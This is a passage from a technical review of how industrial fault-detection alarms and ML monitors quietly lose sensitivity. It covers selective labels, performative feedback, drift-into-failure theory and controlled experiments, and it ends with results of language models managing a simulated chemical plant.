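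A plant can also lose the benefit by feeding the chart differences from a rolling mean. With a 30-day window and an allowance of *k* = 0.5, a climb slower than about 0.032 standard deviations a day produces a difference smaller than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero apart from the effects of scatter. At that rate, vibration rises by almost 12 standard deviations in a year.

### Rare failures

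Counting missed faults measures lost sensitivity more directly than analysing the readings, but there are rarely enough faults to count. Suppose six bearings a year become dangerous and the alarm now misses 11.6% of them, as it did with the highest limit in the earlier worked example. The chance that it catches all six is 0.884⁶, or 48%. At the original miss rate of 1.2%, the chance is 93%. A year without a miss is therefore only about twice as likely at the original rate as at the higher one, so it is only weak evidence of which rate applies.

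If an alarm catches six faults out of six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the plant would need 59 consecutive catches, which would take about ten years, with the software unchanged throughout. If the plant waited for two misses in one year before investigating, an alarm that missed 11.6% of faults would trigger an investigation in only about 15% of years.

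Better maintenance makes the shortage of failure records worse. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions of equipment life, notes that manufacturers build industrial machines to be reliable, so most datasets contain few complete records from first use to failure. The rest are censored, meaning that the machine was still running when observation ended.

A plant can learn more from each fault by recording the score the software gave it. In the bearing example, suppose a sensor deteriorates and the mean score of faulty bearings drops from 3 to 2. With the limit at 1.27, misses rise from 4% to 23%, yet the alarm would still catch all six faults in about one year out of five. The average score of the six would typically fall by 2.4 standard errors, which staff could notice if they also looked up the scores of bearings that failed without an alarm. Lead times provide similar information.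 Seeded-fault tests avoid the ten-year wait for 59 faults, because engineers introduce the faults themselves.

### Missing labels

Even faults that do occur may never be recorded. If a fitter replaces a worn bearing early, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, and staff seldom re-examine a part that an inspection camera has accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the general term "selective labels" for recorded outcomes when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In the paper's main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

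Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

The error can be large in a factory. If a camera inspects 10,000 parts, of which 100 are flawed, and rejects 88 flawed parts and 300 sound ones, its true miss rate is 12%. If inspectors then re-examine every rejected part but only one accepted part in a hundred, they can expect to find 0.12 missed flaws per batch, and in 89% of such batches they will find none. In those batches, the plant's records show all 300 false rejects but none of the 12 missed flaws, so anyone who tunes the camera on these records will make it more lenient.

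If inspectors choose the accepted parts at random, the plant can correct its estimate by counting each flaw they find as 100. The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy, and inspectors would need about 83 batches to find ten missed flaws. The plant should still check accepted parts at random, and should decide how many to check by how quickly it needs to notice a change.

Bias from maintenance is harder to correct than bias from inspection. If fitters replace every bearing that scores above 2, the plant has no outcomes for those bearings, and reweighting the other records cannot supply them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the data contain every relevant fact about each case.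 Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more people, and researchers can use the additional outcomes to evaluate a stricter rule. A plant could compare lenient and cautious maintenance planners in the same way, but only if both dealt with similar machines.

Recent maintenance research shows how these gaps enter a dataset. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) counts an event as a failure when at least two of three sources support it: operator logs, fault codes from the machine's controller and maintenance records. Experts settle the ambiguous cases. This helps avoid false labels, but a fault that nobody noticed and no controller registered will be missing from all three sources. The study also treats planned maintenance as background information, not as a failure,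 where the schedule was available. That is reasonable for predicting breakdowns, but the data may not show that a badly worn bearing replaced on schedule had been dangerous.

An inexpensive remedy is to dismantle the parts that fitters remove and to record their condition. This shows whether each part was worn, but not when it would have failed.

### Models that change their own training data

Retraining can turn missing labels into a feedback loop. The theory of **performative prediction** covers predictions that change the outcome they predict. Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that such predictions can either fulfil themselves or prove themselves wrong. A correct failure warning usually proves itself wrong, because a fitter replaces the part, such as a bearing,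 before it fails.

In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use, whereas ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a deployed model influences its surroundings, the surroundings produce new data, and engineers retrain the model on those data. The cycle may settle at a performatively stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

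In the bearing example, suppose fitters replace every bearing that triggers the alarm, and the database counts only bearings that fail in service. Worn bearings produce 1% of readings, and the limit starts at 1.27, where the alarm misses 4.1% of them, so the recorded base rate is 0.04%. Retraining on that figure would move the limit to 2.33, but the permitted band ends at 2.0, where the alarm misses 15.9% of worn bearings. More bearings now fail in service, so the recorded base rate rises to 0.16%, and the next retraining lowers the limit to 1.88. After a few more rounds the limit settles near 1.92, where the alarm misses about 14% of worn bearings.

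At that point the recorded base rate matches the base rate assumed in the model, so further retraining changes nothing. The limit has stayed inside its band throughout. Checking the model's assumptions against the failure database would reveal no error, even though the miss rate has more than tripled. If the database also included the worn bearings that fitters removed, the recorded base rate would be 1% and the limit would stay at 1.27.

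### Monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes

Because outcomes arrive late and incomplete, many monitoring systems look for changes in the input data instead. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, built such a system for vacuum pumping at a steel manufacturer. It compares the distribution of recent data with a reference distribution, and retrains and redeploys the model if the difference exceeds a threshold. They report a 12% improvement in model performance.

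Input monitoring works without fault labels and can respond within minutes to a broken sensor or a new raw material, but it cannot establish whether the alarm still catches faults. A new lubricant might shift every reading without affecting the miss rate, and a serious loss of sensitivity might barely change the inputs. In the earlier bearing example, the mean score of faulty bearings falls from 3 to 2, which raises the miss rate from 4% to 23% at a limit of 1.27. Faulty bearings produce only 1% of readings, so the average of all scores falls by 0.01. A monitor of that average would need roughly 100,000 readings before the change amounted to three standard errors.

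If wear causes the change in the data, automatic retraining makes the model learn the worn state, just as a rolling baseline does. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a physical explanation before they accept a new reference, and by keeping the old one for comparison.

Outcome monitoring measures effective sensitivity directly, but it is limited by the small numbers and missing labels described above. Input monitoring is therefore useful for deciding when to look, but only examined parts, investigated failures and seeded faults can reveal the miss rate.

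### Averages, alarm counts and band checks

A plant with good outcome data can still stop detecting one type of fault without noticing. Dhande and colleagues used a synthetic test set of 2,000 machines, of which 66 fail. Judging by the numbers for the full dataset, about nine of the 66 are tool-wear failures, and the rest involve heat, power or overstrain. Suppose one model misses nine failures spread across all the types, while its replacement misses all nine tool-wear failures and nothing else. Both catch 57 of the 66, so if they also raise the same number of false alarms, their accuracy, precision and recall are identical.

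Such a swap is plausible because models with similar overall performance often disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) warns that this can lead to conflicting maintenance recommendations. Measuring recall separately for each type of fault would reveal the loss of tool-wear detection. Small numbers limit this check too, because a model that catches nine faults out of nine could still have a miss rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence.

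Alarm counts can be even more misleading, because a drop in alarms may appear on a dashboard as an improvement. In the bearing example, with 10,000 readings and a base rate of 1%, raising the limit from 1.27 to 1.80 cuts alarms from about 1,110 to 440 and raises the share that are correct from 9% to 20%. Fitters waste less time and managers see better figures, but missed faults rise from about 4 to 12. The dashboard would look almost the same after a genuine improvement, such as switching to the better sensor described earlier with a limit of 1.82, which would also give about 440 alarms but miss only one or two faults.

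The plant can distinguish the two cases by keeping the old limit running in the background and inspecting some of the machines that only the old limit would have flagged. Here the two limits disagree on about 670 readings, and about one in 90 of these comes from a faulty bearing. The inspections are tedious, but even a random sample provides evidence about missed faults, which an alarm count cannot.

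An auditor's band check tests each nominal value separately, so it does not measure the combined effect of several permitted changes. Suppose an engineer raises an alarm limit, lengthens the averaging period and extends the inspection interval, and each change preserves 95% of the detections that remained before it. All three settings can pass the audit, but together they preserve only 86% of the original detections. A better check would estimate the miss rate under all current settings and compare it with the estimate that justified the band. The comparison should always go back to the original approval, as in SINTEF's rules for test intervals.

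## Theory and simulation of production pressure in organisations

Managers who need output have reasons to put off comparing today's miss rate with the one originally approved, because the comparison costs money and may bring unwelcome news. Safety researchers studied this kind of pressure long before factories used machine learning. Their theories describe how sensible people let a safety margin shrink, and modellers have turned some of these theories into simulations.

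### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Past one boundary the firm fails economically, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

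People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. They learn from these variations which methods are cheaper or easier, and their practice drifts towards those methods. On the solvent pump, a higher alarm limit suits both the production manager, who wants fewer stoppages, and the fitter, who wants to open fewer healthy bearings.

Layers of protection hide the movement, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others work. Suppose six bearings a year become dangerous, the alarm misses 1.2% of them, and an automatic trip stops 99% of the pumps that the alarm misses. The trip then has to act about once every 14 years, and a failure gets past both layers about once every 1,400 years. If the alarm's miss rate rises to 11.6%, those intervals fall to about 17 months and 140 years. The plant's accident record would probably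 be blank in both cases, but a count of trips could eventually reveal the change.

Rasmussen doubts that wider margins last, since people adapt to them. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible, and argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that will shrink unpredictably. For an alarm, this would mean showing operators both the current limit and its estimated miss rate.

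### Whether anyone breaks a rule

According to Rasmussen, workers practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power stations. The rule-writer cannot foresee every local condition, and civil servants can strike by following all their rules. Investigators can therefore nearly always find a violation after an accident, but it may explain very little.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle launch. It describes how a group accepts a departure from its original technical expectations, nothing terrible happens, and the group comes to treat the departure as normal. Its members may follow every formal procedure throughout.

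In "drift into failure", the approved rule itself can change. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes an airline that lengthened the intervals for greasing and checking a critical part in its aircraft's tails. The greasing interval grew from the manufacturer's first recommendation of 300–350 flight hours to about 2,550. Dekker writes of the longer intervals between wear checks, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." The maintenance work may still have broken rules, because the recovered part showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last interval.

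| Account | What changes | Does anyone break a rule? | What an audit of settings might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Everyday practice | Often, in small and sensible ways | Many deviations, few of them important |
| Vaughan | The group's idea of an acceptable result | Not necessarily; the group accepts departures from its earlier expectations | Little, if the group documented its acceptance |
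| Dekker | The approved rule or interval | Not necessarily | Nothing, if it uses only the latest approval |

A threshold that becomes less sensitive while staying within its permitted band is closest to Dekker's account of drift into failure. The band is approved in advance, so a committee does not even have to agree to each step.

### Weak feedback and quiet periods

Rasmussen also treats safety as a control problem, and warns that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a full accident model on similar ideas. In her account, safety depends on constraints, such as "no pump may run with a dangerously worn bearing", and on the controllers that enforce them, which include software, operators, managers and regulators. Each controller acts on a model of the process below it and needs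 feedback to keep that model accurate. If the feedback is weak, a controller can keep making decisions that would have been reasonable for an earlier state of the plant.

Feedback about production is usually much better than feedback about safety. Dekker points out that greasing an aircraft part less often immediately saves a measurable amount of time and money, while nobody can easily measure how much it reduces safety. A successful flight then appears to confirm the decision.

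The same loop can raise an alarm limit:

1. Fitters find several healthy bearings after alarms, and the plant raises the limit.
2. False alarms fall immediately, and no pump fails for some months.
3. Managers take the quiet months as proof that the old limit was too strict.
4. The plant raises the limit again, and treats the last setting as its starting point.

Suppose a plant starts with a limit of 0.75 on the fault-score scale of the earlier bearing example, where the alarm misses 1.2% of dangerous bearings. Two bearings become dangerous each year. After every year without a miss, the plant raises the limit by 0.25, up to a permitted maximum of 2.0. It has a 60% chance of reaching that maximum in five years without a miss. The alarm then misses 15.9% of dangerous bearings, even though the plant can cite a year without a miss to justify each increase.

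Lowering the limit by one step after each year with a miss would not help much. In the long run the plant would still spend about two years in three at the top of the band, because even there 71% of years pass without a miss.

### A bank whose standards fell and stayed down

System dynamics is a method for simulating such loops. The modeller writes equations for quantities that build up and drain away, such as orders, staff or experience, and for the feedback between them. *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, by Shire, Jun and Robinson, reviews forty studies that applied system dynamics to safety.

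*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) presents one of the better-calibrated models, which covers service quality in a consumer lending centre at a major British bank. Oliva and Sterman fitted it using statistical estimates, interviews, observations and archival data. When demand exceeds capacity, staff can work overtime or spend less time on each customer. Both responses reduce the immediate pressure, but managers and staff may then adjust their idea of good service to what they have recently delivered, which makes the staff shortage look smaller than it is. Oliva and Sterman found that temporary increases in demand led to a permanent fall in service standards and a loss of revenue.

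The same thing could happen to inspection. Suppose inspectors spend 60 minutes on each machine, and a busy quarter brings 20% more machines but no more inspectors. The time per machine falls to 50 minutes. If managers use that figure to plan staffing when demand returns to normal, they will conclude that they need a sixth fewer inspectors, and 50 minutes will become the standard without anyone having decided that a shorter inspection is good enough. The bank study supports this mechanism, but the outcome it examined was poor service, so it does not show how many hazards a shorter inspection would miss.

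### A simulated mine

*A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) models the Canadian coal mine where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. The model links production, mine capacity, staffing and safety. In its most dangerous feedback loop, incidents destroy mine capacity, so orders pile up. Management then pushes harder for production and gives less attention to safety, which causes more incidents.

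Other loops counteract this one. A high incident rate eventually makes managers act, and it makes miners more careful because they could be hurt. But the first loop also works in reverse, so managers relax when incidents are rare. The psychologist James Reason called this the danger of the "unrocked boat".

Cooke set the contract rate at 5,500 tonnes of coal a week and started most runs with 70 miners. These are the main results:

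| Simulated conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| One miner at the start, no incidents | Safety commitment falls, miners get little training, and the mine needs 85 of them |
| One miner at the start, 0.1 incidents a week | Managers provide training, and 69 miners are enough |
| 70 miners, one incident a week, each costing 1% of capacity | The backlog is under control within a year, but incidents peak after about 100 weeks and fluctuate for years |
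| 70 miners, four incidents a week, each costing 5% of capacity | Capacity falls to a third within a year and the incident rate accelerates |
| As above, but with production pressure barely affecting safety commitment | The incident rate stays under control and returns to normal after about 900 weeks |

The run without incidents shows the quiet-period loop most clearly, and the mine ended up with a less experienced workforce than when it had occasional incidents. This follows directly from Cooke's assumption that commitment responds to incidents, so it illustrates the theory but is not independent evidence for it. The run with one incident a week has a more practical implication, that incident figures can stay good while the effort behind them is already declining. In that run, the incident rate reached its lowest point as much as 50 weeks after management's commitment had peaked.

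The outcome depends heavily on the exponent that sets how strongly production pressure reduces management's commitment to safety. In the fourth run, lowering it to 0.3 stopped the runaway growth, although incidents then swung between 15 and 50 a week. In a simple power law, an exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the pressure cuts the response by about 19%. The final run used 0.01, which makes the cut less than 1%. Nobody had measured this exponent at Westray. *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk* (Cooke and Rohleder, 2005) likewise notes that the same simulated production system can run safely or end in disaster, depending on its parameters.

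Cooke based the structure of his model of the Westray mine disaster on the public inquiry and published accounts. He reports that management students drew similar diagrams when he asked them what caused the disaster. He acknowledges that many of the relationships describing human behaviour had not been tested empirically. Westray is a poor example of drift within the rules, because safety infractions there were common. The simulation therefore shows how production pressure could reinforce itself, but not how often it does so in a plant that keeps to its approved limits.

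### When software makes the small adjustments

Neither simulation included learning software, so applying these theories to such software is an analogy, though much of it holds. A cost function that counts false stops but omits most missed faults favours fewer stops, a one-sided pressure like that from managers in Rasmussen's account. If engineers judge each retrained model only against the last version, they repeat the small steps Dekker describes. Responsibility can also be split in the same way among programs. One may set the alarm, another schedule inspections and a third raise throughput, each improving its own figures. Rasmussen observed that the safe boundary for one decision-maker depends on what the others have already done.

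Software does not get tired, so the pressure to save effort disappears unless engineers include the fitters' workload in its costs, as Wang and Rachev's queueing model does. Software can also keep far better records. Dekker reports that the airline's technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, so nobody could see the trend. A program can log every change with its date and old value, and engineers can restore an earlier version in minutes, whereas Cooke's simulated managers and miners took years to recover their commitment. But neither the log nor an audit of settings shows how many faults the alarm misses.

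Staff who supply training data may hide mistakes because they fear blame, even though the software itself has no such fear. A fitter who skipped an inspection might record "no fault found", and the next model would learn from that entry as if it were true.

Cooke's miners became more cautious when incidents rose because they were in danger themselves. An optimiser will not do the same unless engineers build in a constraint, such as a cap on misses. It can also make changes much faster. Dekker's airline lengthened its greasing interval four times from 1985 to 1996, whereas a model that retrains every week could make four changes in a month. A yearly review that might have caught the airline's drift could easily come too late for such a model.

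### The hindsight objection

Critics argue that drift is a story people tell after an accident. Robert Long, in the blog post *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure* (2025), complains that safety writers call an uneventful period success, then call the same period drift once something goes wrong. Tucker, in *The Westray Mine Disaster and its Aftermath*, argues that people use claims about causes to assign moral, legal and political responsibility. Attributing an accident to drift could help managers by spreading the blame across a whole system.

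Theories of drift can fit almost any history if the warning signs of an accident look like normal work. *Drifting into failure* (2014) describes the risk that builds up before an accident as essentially unrecognised, and Dekker says that in very safe systems normal work, rather than incidents, precedes accidents. Plants that never have an accident also lengthen maintenance intervals and cut budgets, and a theory based only on accidents cannot explain why these plants avoided one.

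Drift should leave measurable traces before anything goes wrong. Margins should shrink and later layers of protection should act more often, and both changes should happen faster where production pressure is higher. Settings should also move mostly in one direction. If a plant changed 20 alarm limits and loosening and tightening were equally likely, 17 or more would be loosened only about once in 800 cases. That result alone would not prove that safety had declined. The plant would also have to estimate the miss rate, and researchers would have to compare the plant with others under less pressure, including those that had no accident.

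Process plants are a good place for operators to try comparing current data with the conditions for safe operation throughout a plant's life. Rasmussen notes that risk analysis can already be used to define those conditions for tightly coupled plants with technical defences, whereas the methods for less structured work were still a research problem when he wrote.

In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, a proposal for monitoring software systems, Krasnovsky (2026) warns that ordinary distance measures can confuse safe trade-offs with growing risk when the data are shares of a total. Suppose a maintenance team spends 60% of its time on repairs, 30% on planned replacement and 10% on inspection. An ordinary distance measure gives the same size to a shift of five percentage points from repairs to replacement and a shift of five points from inspection to repairs, although the second halves inspection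 time. A standard ratio-based measure makes the second change about 3.5 times as large as the first. Someone who knows the plant would still have to judge whether the lost inspections mattered.

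## Controlled experiments on monitoring algorithms and on people

The controlled experiments described here tested software, so they show how monitoring algorithms lose sensitivity but offer little evidence about the operators and inspectors who use them.

### Monitors that relearn normal behaviour

Many readings in a chemical plant rise and fall together, so engineers often monitor them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA combines correlated readings into a few summary variables that capture their usual pattern. On the solvent pump, for example, motor current normally rises with flow. One PCA statistic, T², becomes large when both readings are unusually high but still in proportion. Another, the squared prediction error, becomes large when current rises without flow, perhaps because a damaged bearing is dragging on the shaft.

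A PCA model goes out of date as equipment ages and raw materials change. The textbook chapter *Monitoring multivariate time-varying processes* explains that both the model and its alarm limits may have to adapt, but that the adapted model must still detect abnormal behaviour. Moving-window PCA refits the model to recent readings. This re-estimates the correlations as well as the averages, so it can end up treating a slow fault as normal, as a rolling baseline does. On the pump, the refitted model would gradually include the extra current in the normal relationship between current and flow.

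Wang, Kruger and Irwin (2005), in *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA*, developed a faster version of moving window PCA and added a delay, much like the guard band used in disease surveillance. Their monitor compares each new observation with a model fitted a set number of steps earlier. They found that using this older model instead of the most recent one improved the detection of slowly developing drifts in complex chemical systems.

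Even a monitor that never relearns can miss a fault that hardly disturbs the readings. Researchers often test monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant derived from a real chemical process. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that several studies found three of the simulation's standard faults unobservable or difficult to diagnose. Adding recent history to PCA did not improve detection much. Combining PCA with a cumulative sum detected the faults, but only a relatively long time after they began. Such late detection is useful only if the fault takes even longer to become dangerous.

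Designers also trade speed for fewer false alarms. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of AI agents for running chemical processes through faults, takes a sample every half-minute and confirms a fault only when a monitoring statistic exceeds its limit three times in a row. The monitor uses a PCA model fitted to about 25 hours of simulated normal operation. Its inputs include the controllers' outputs as well as the process measurements, which helps because a controller can mask a fault, for instance by steadily opening a cooling valve to keep a temperature constant. In the initial protocol, an alarm or a pump-trip signal does not by itself prompt the agents to make a decision.

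Suppose that each sample from a healthy process has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others. A monitor that reacts to single samples would then raise a false alarm about every 50 minutes, while the three-in-a-row rule would raise one about every 350 days. The rule adds little delay for a severe fault that pushes 90% of samples over the limit, which it detects in about two minutes on average. For a weak fault that pushes only a quarter of samples over, the rule increases the average detection time from two minutes to about 42. Successive readings in a real plant are correlated, which would make the contrast smaller, but the rule would still delay the detection of weak faults most.

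### A limit at the 95th percentile

Using two limits can guard against a poorly chosen one. Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps*, did this with data from a large centrifugal pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf region. They counted readings above a fixed engineering limit as critical alerts, and readings below that limit but above the 95th percentile of past values as early warnings.

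| Reading | Fixed limit | 95th percentile | Alerts from fixed limit | Alerts from 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration (mm/s) | 5.0 | 1.64 | 0 | 37 |
| Temperature (°C) | 80 | 55.01 | 0 | 36 |
| Flow (m³/h) | 2,800 | 2,666.74 | 0 | 37 |
| Pressure (bar) | 6.0 | 4.77 | 0 | 37 |
| Current (A) | 240 | 231.89 | 0 | 35 |

Alghtus and colleagues conclude that the percentile limit detects early deviations better. But about 5% of any set of readings lie above its own 95th percentile, so a healthy pump would have produced the same number of warnings. To show that the warnings were useful, the researchers would have needed to know the pump's condition at the time.

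Pairing the limits is still sensible. If the plant recalculated the percentile from a rolling window, nearly every new reading would be among the highest in the window while vibration climbed steadily, and would cause a warning. Once vibration stopped rising, even at a dangerous level, the window would fill with high readings and warnings would fall back to about 5% of readings. A fixed limit would keep triggering warnings if vibration stayed above it. But both limits in the study apply only to high readings, so neither would trigger a warning if the pump lost flow.

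The pump data contained no critical alerts, so the researchers created some by raising one sensor's reading at a time to about 15–35% above its fixed limit. They then trained three machine-learning models to classify the readings, and one, a random forest, reached 99–100% accuracy. That result is not very impressive, because the fixed limit alone would have caught every artificial fault. The researchers also gave the models the same readings they had used to assign the labels, so the models mainly had to learn two known limits.

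The third model, a support vector machine, missed nearly all the injected critical alerts. It was still 94–95% accurate because most readings were normal.

### A faster milling machine

More realistic evidence comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) reports three case studies of how models perform when conditions change after training. The first used a small milling machine that cut pockets into aluminium plates. Jourdan wore down some of the cutting tools with a diamond file, then trained seven models to tell worn tools from healthy ones based on ten-second vibration recordings. The models were then tested, without retraining, on recordings made under changed conditions.

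| Condition | Average accuracy | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 98.5% | 95.4–100% |
| Plate mounted slightly crooked | 95.8% | 92.6–96.7% |
| Different spindle motor | 83.4% | 77.8–88.1% |
| Cutter with three cutting edges instead of two | 55.1% | 44.0–77.4% |
| Feed rate raised by 10% | 53.7% | 45.2–66.0% |

A plant might make the last change to increase output. It lowered accuracy more than fitting a different type of cutter did, and Jourdan notes that a machine operator would have no obvious sign of the loss.

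An accuracy of 54% resembles guessing, but for some models the errors went heavily in one direction. Jourdan also gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Together, the two figures reveal how many worn tools a model caught:

share of recordings correctly flagged as worn = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

At the higher feed rate, this share was 24% for a support-vector classifier, so at least 24% of the recordings must have come from worn tools. The share was only 1.6% for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each recording by the most similar ones in its training data. That model must have missed at least 93% of the recordings from worn tools. By the same calculation, two of the three neural networks missed at least 83% and 88%. The models and their cut-offs had not changed. In a plant, a process engineer could similarly raise the feed rate by an approved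 amount and unknowingly disable the wear alarm.

The filed tools had two clearly separate levels of wear. This probably made the original task easier than it would be with tools that wear gradually, and so raised the accuracy from which the drop was measured.

### Detecting that conditions have changed

Jourdan also tested whether software could detect the changed conditions without knowing which tools were worn. Each test compared the latest 50 recordings, about eight minutes of milling, with reference data. Standard statistical tests flagged almost everything, including data recorded under the original conditions. Eight minutes of milling may involve only a few tools in similar states, so the recordings naturally differ from reference data covering all of them. In a plant, constant false alarms would give staff good reason to switch off the detector.

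Jourdan's solution was to compare the recent recordings only with the most similar ones in the reference set. On recordings made at the higher feed rate, this raised the F1 score from 0.67, the score for flagging everything, to between 0.88 and 0.92. With features learned by a neural network, the score reached as much as 0.99. The method also rarely flagged the crooked plate, which was correct because that change had barely affected accuracy. These results are good evidence that a plant can detect some damaging changes quickly and without fault labels.

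Monitoring a model's confidence was much less reliable. It worked well for the random forest, with F1 scores of 0.89–0.93 at the higher feed rate, but scored no more than 0.07 for the nearest-neighbour model. The nearest-neighbour model's confidence therefore showed almost no drop, even though the model missed at least 93% of worn-tool recordings.

No single alarm setting was best in every test. Jourdan suggests starting with a moderate significance level and lowering it if false drift alarms occur regularly. This is practical, but it relies on the same one-sided feedback that can push up an alarm limit. Lowering the level helped in some tests but reduced the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.95 with the neural-network features. The changed conditions were fully present from the first recording in each test, so the experiment did not measure how the detector responds to drift that builds up over months.

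### The same parts, eighteen months later

The second case study covered a longer period. Jourdan used data from an industrial machining centre that had milled 392 pockets in steel plates in 2020 and another 196 about 18 months later. The machine, the experimental design and the deliberate disturbances were the same, but the equipment had aged and the season had changed. Eight models used the machine's internal signals to predict whether a circular feature was within tolerance, and their average accuracy fell from 94.1% to 52.1%.

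That average combines two different kinds of failure. Five of the models had learned from examples of good and bad parts. If about 21% of the test parts were out of tolerance, the same share as among the later parts, these models' scores imply that each caught only about a third of the bad ones. The other three models were anomaly detectors, which had learned only from good parts. They still caught roughly 70–89% of the bad parts, but they also rejected 84–96% of the good ones.

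The anomaly detectors were 22–27% accurate, compared with 63–72% for the other models. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore keep a model that misses two bad parts in three. In a plant, the anomaly detectors' failure would be obvious because they would reject nearly everything and somebody would investigate, whereas the other models would let most defects through while the line kept moving.

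Drift detection could have warned of both failures. In the best case, a monitor tracking one anomaly detector's scores separated the old data from the new perfectly. But the study had only two measurement periods, so it could not show how early in the 18 months a warning would have come. It also measured the quality of a milled part rather than missed hazards, so the result applies to inspection in general.

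### Retraining with every batch

A drift detector cannot distinguish a permanent fault from a change in normal conditions. Jourdan's third case study dealt with this problem at a pigment factory, where the mesh in a vibrating sieve sometimes tears and lets oversized particles through. Researchers tore the mesh with a sharp object partway through each of four trial runs on a test machine. The vibration of an intact mesh differed greatly between runs, partly because of changes in mesh size and mounting, so a single model could not cover every run.

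The solution was to train a new model at the start of every run. In the trials, each model learned from the first 20% of the run, when the mesh was intact. The best type of model gave a torn mesh a higher anomaly score than an intact one about 91% of the time. In the working factory, the system trains a new model on the first two hours after each product changeover.

This procedure assumes that the mesh is intact for those two hours. Jourdan says that experts at the site confirmed the assumption, but also calls it a major limitation, because the system cannot detect a tear during training. The model would then treat the torn mesh's vibration as normal for the rest of the batch, which can last days or weeks. Inspecting the mesh after training, before the new model goes into use, would remove much of this risk.

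The factory has run the system on two sieves since late 2023. Two tears had occurred by the time Jourdan reported the results, and a later check confirmed that the system had detected both. This is encouraging, but with only two tears, the true miss rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

More recent work has automated retraining further. Bayram and colleagues built such a system for a steel plant and report that their model reached an R² of 94%, which measures how closely its predictions match the recorded values. R² suits a model that predicts a quantity, but it does not show whether retraining changed the number of faults the system would catch. A plant that uses the predictions for protection would need to test this separately.

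### Optimisers and weak spots in a model

An optimiser can reduce safety without altering an alarm if it moves a process to a point where its own model is inaccurate. Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*, examined this possibility in a simulated refinery unit. They trained neural networks on 817 simulation runs, and an optimiser used the networks to choose the blend of crude oils and the heating and cooling duties. The optimiser aimed for high output and low energy use, within limits on carbon dioxide and on how far the settings could differ from the training data.

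A second network estimated how wrong the first one was likely to be at each chosen point. In eight runs with different carbon dioxide limits, every solution satisfied the constraints and lay in a region where the second network predicted an unusually large error in the flow of fuel oil. Only 12 of 123 ordinary test points fell in such a region. In another set of runs, however, six of nine solutions lay where the model was strong.

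The errors were tiny. The largest predicted error was about 0.1 kg/s in a flow of 44 kg/s, and the experiment did not involve a safety threshold. The finding matters more where an optimiser works close to a limit. If it holds a furnace at a predicted 2°C below the alarm temperature and the prediction is 3°C too low, the furnace is already 1°C above the limit. A separate temperature sensor would still trigger the alarm, but an alarm that relied on the same model would not. Ansar and colleagues suggest a useful precaution of estimating the model's error at the chosen settings before an operator applies them.

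### A language model that kept a plant running

The strongest contrary evidence is an experiment in which software managed abnormal situations well. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a language model placed above the basic controls of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The model received a summary of the plant's condition and could change control targets within limits, switch on ready-made protective controls, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. Separate software checked each action before applying it.

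The test covered 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. Five scenarios required no action, five led the basic controls to trip the plant, and three required a change of product that the basic controls could not follow. The main measure was whether the plant was still running within its hard limits after 48 hours.

| Control system | Episodes within limits (of 39) |
|---|---|
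| Basic controls | 24 |
| Basic controls with expert-designed advanced controls | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |

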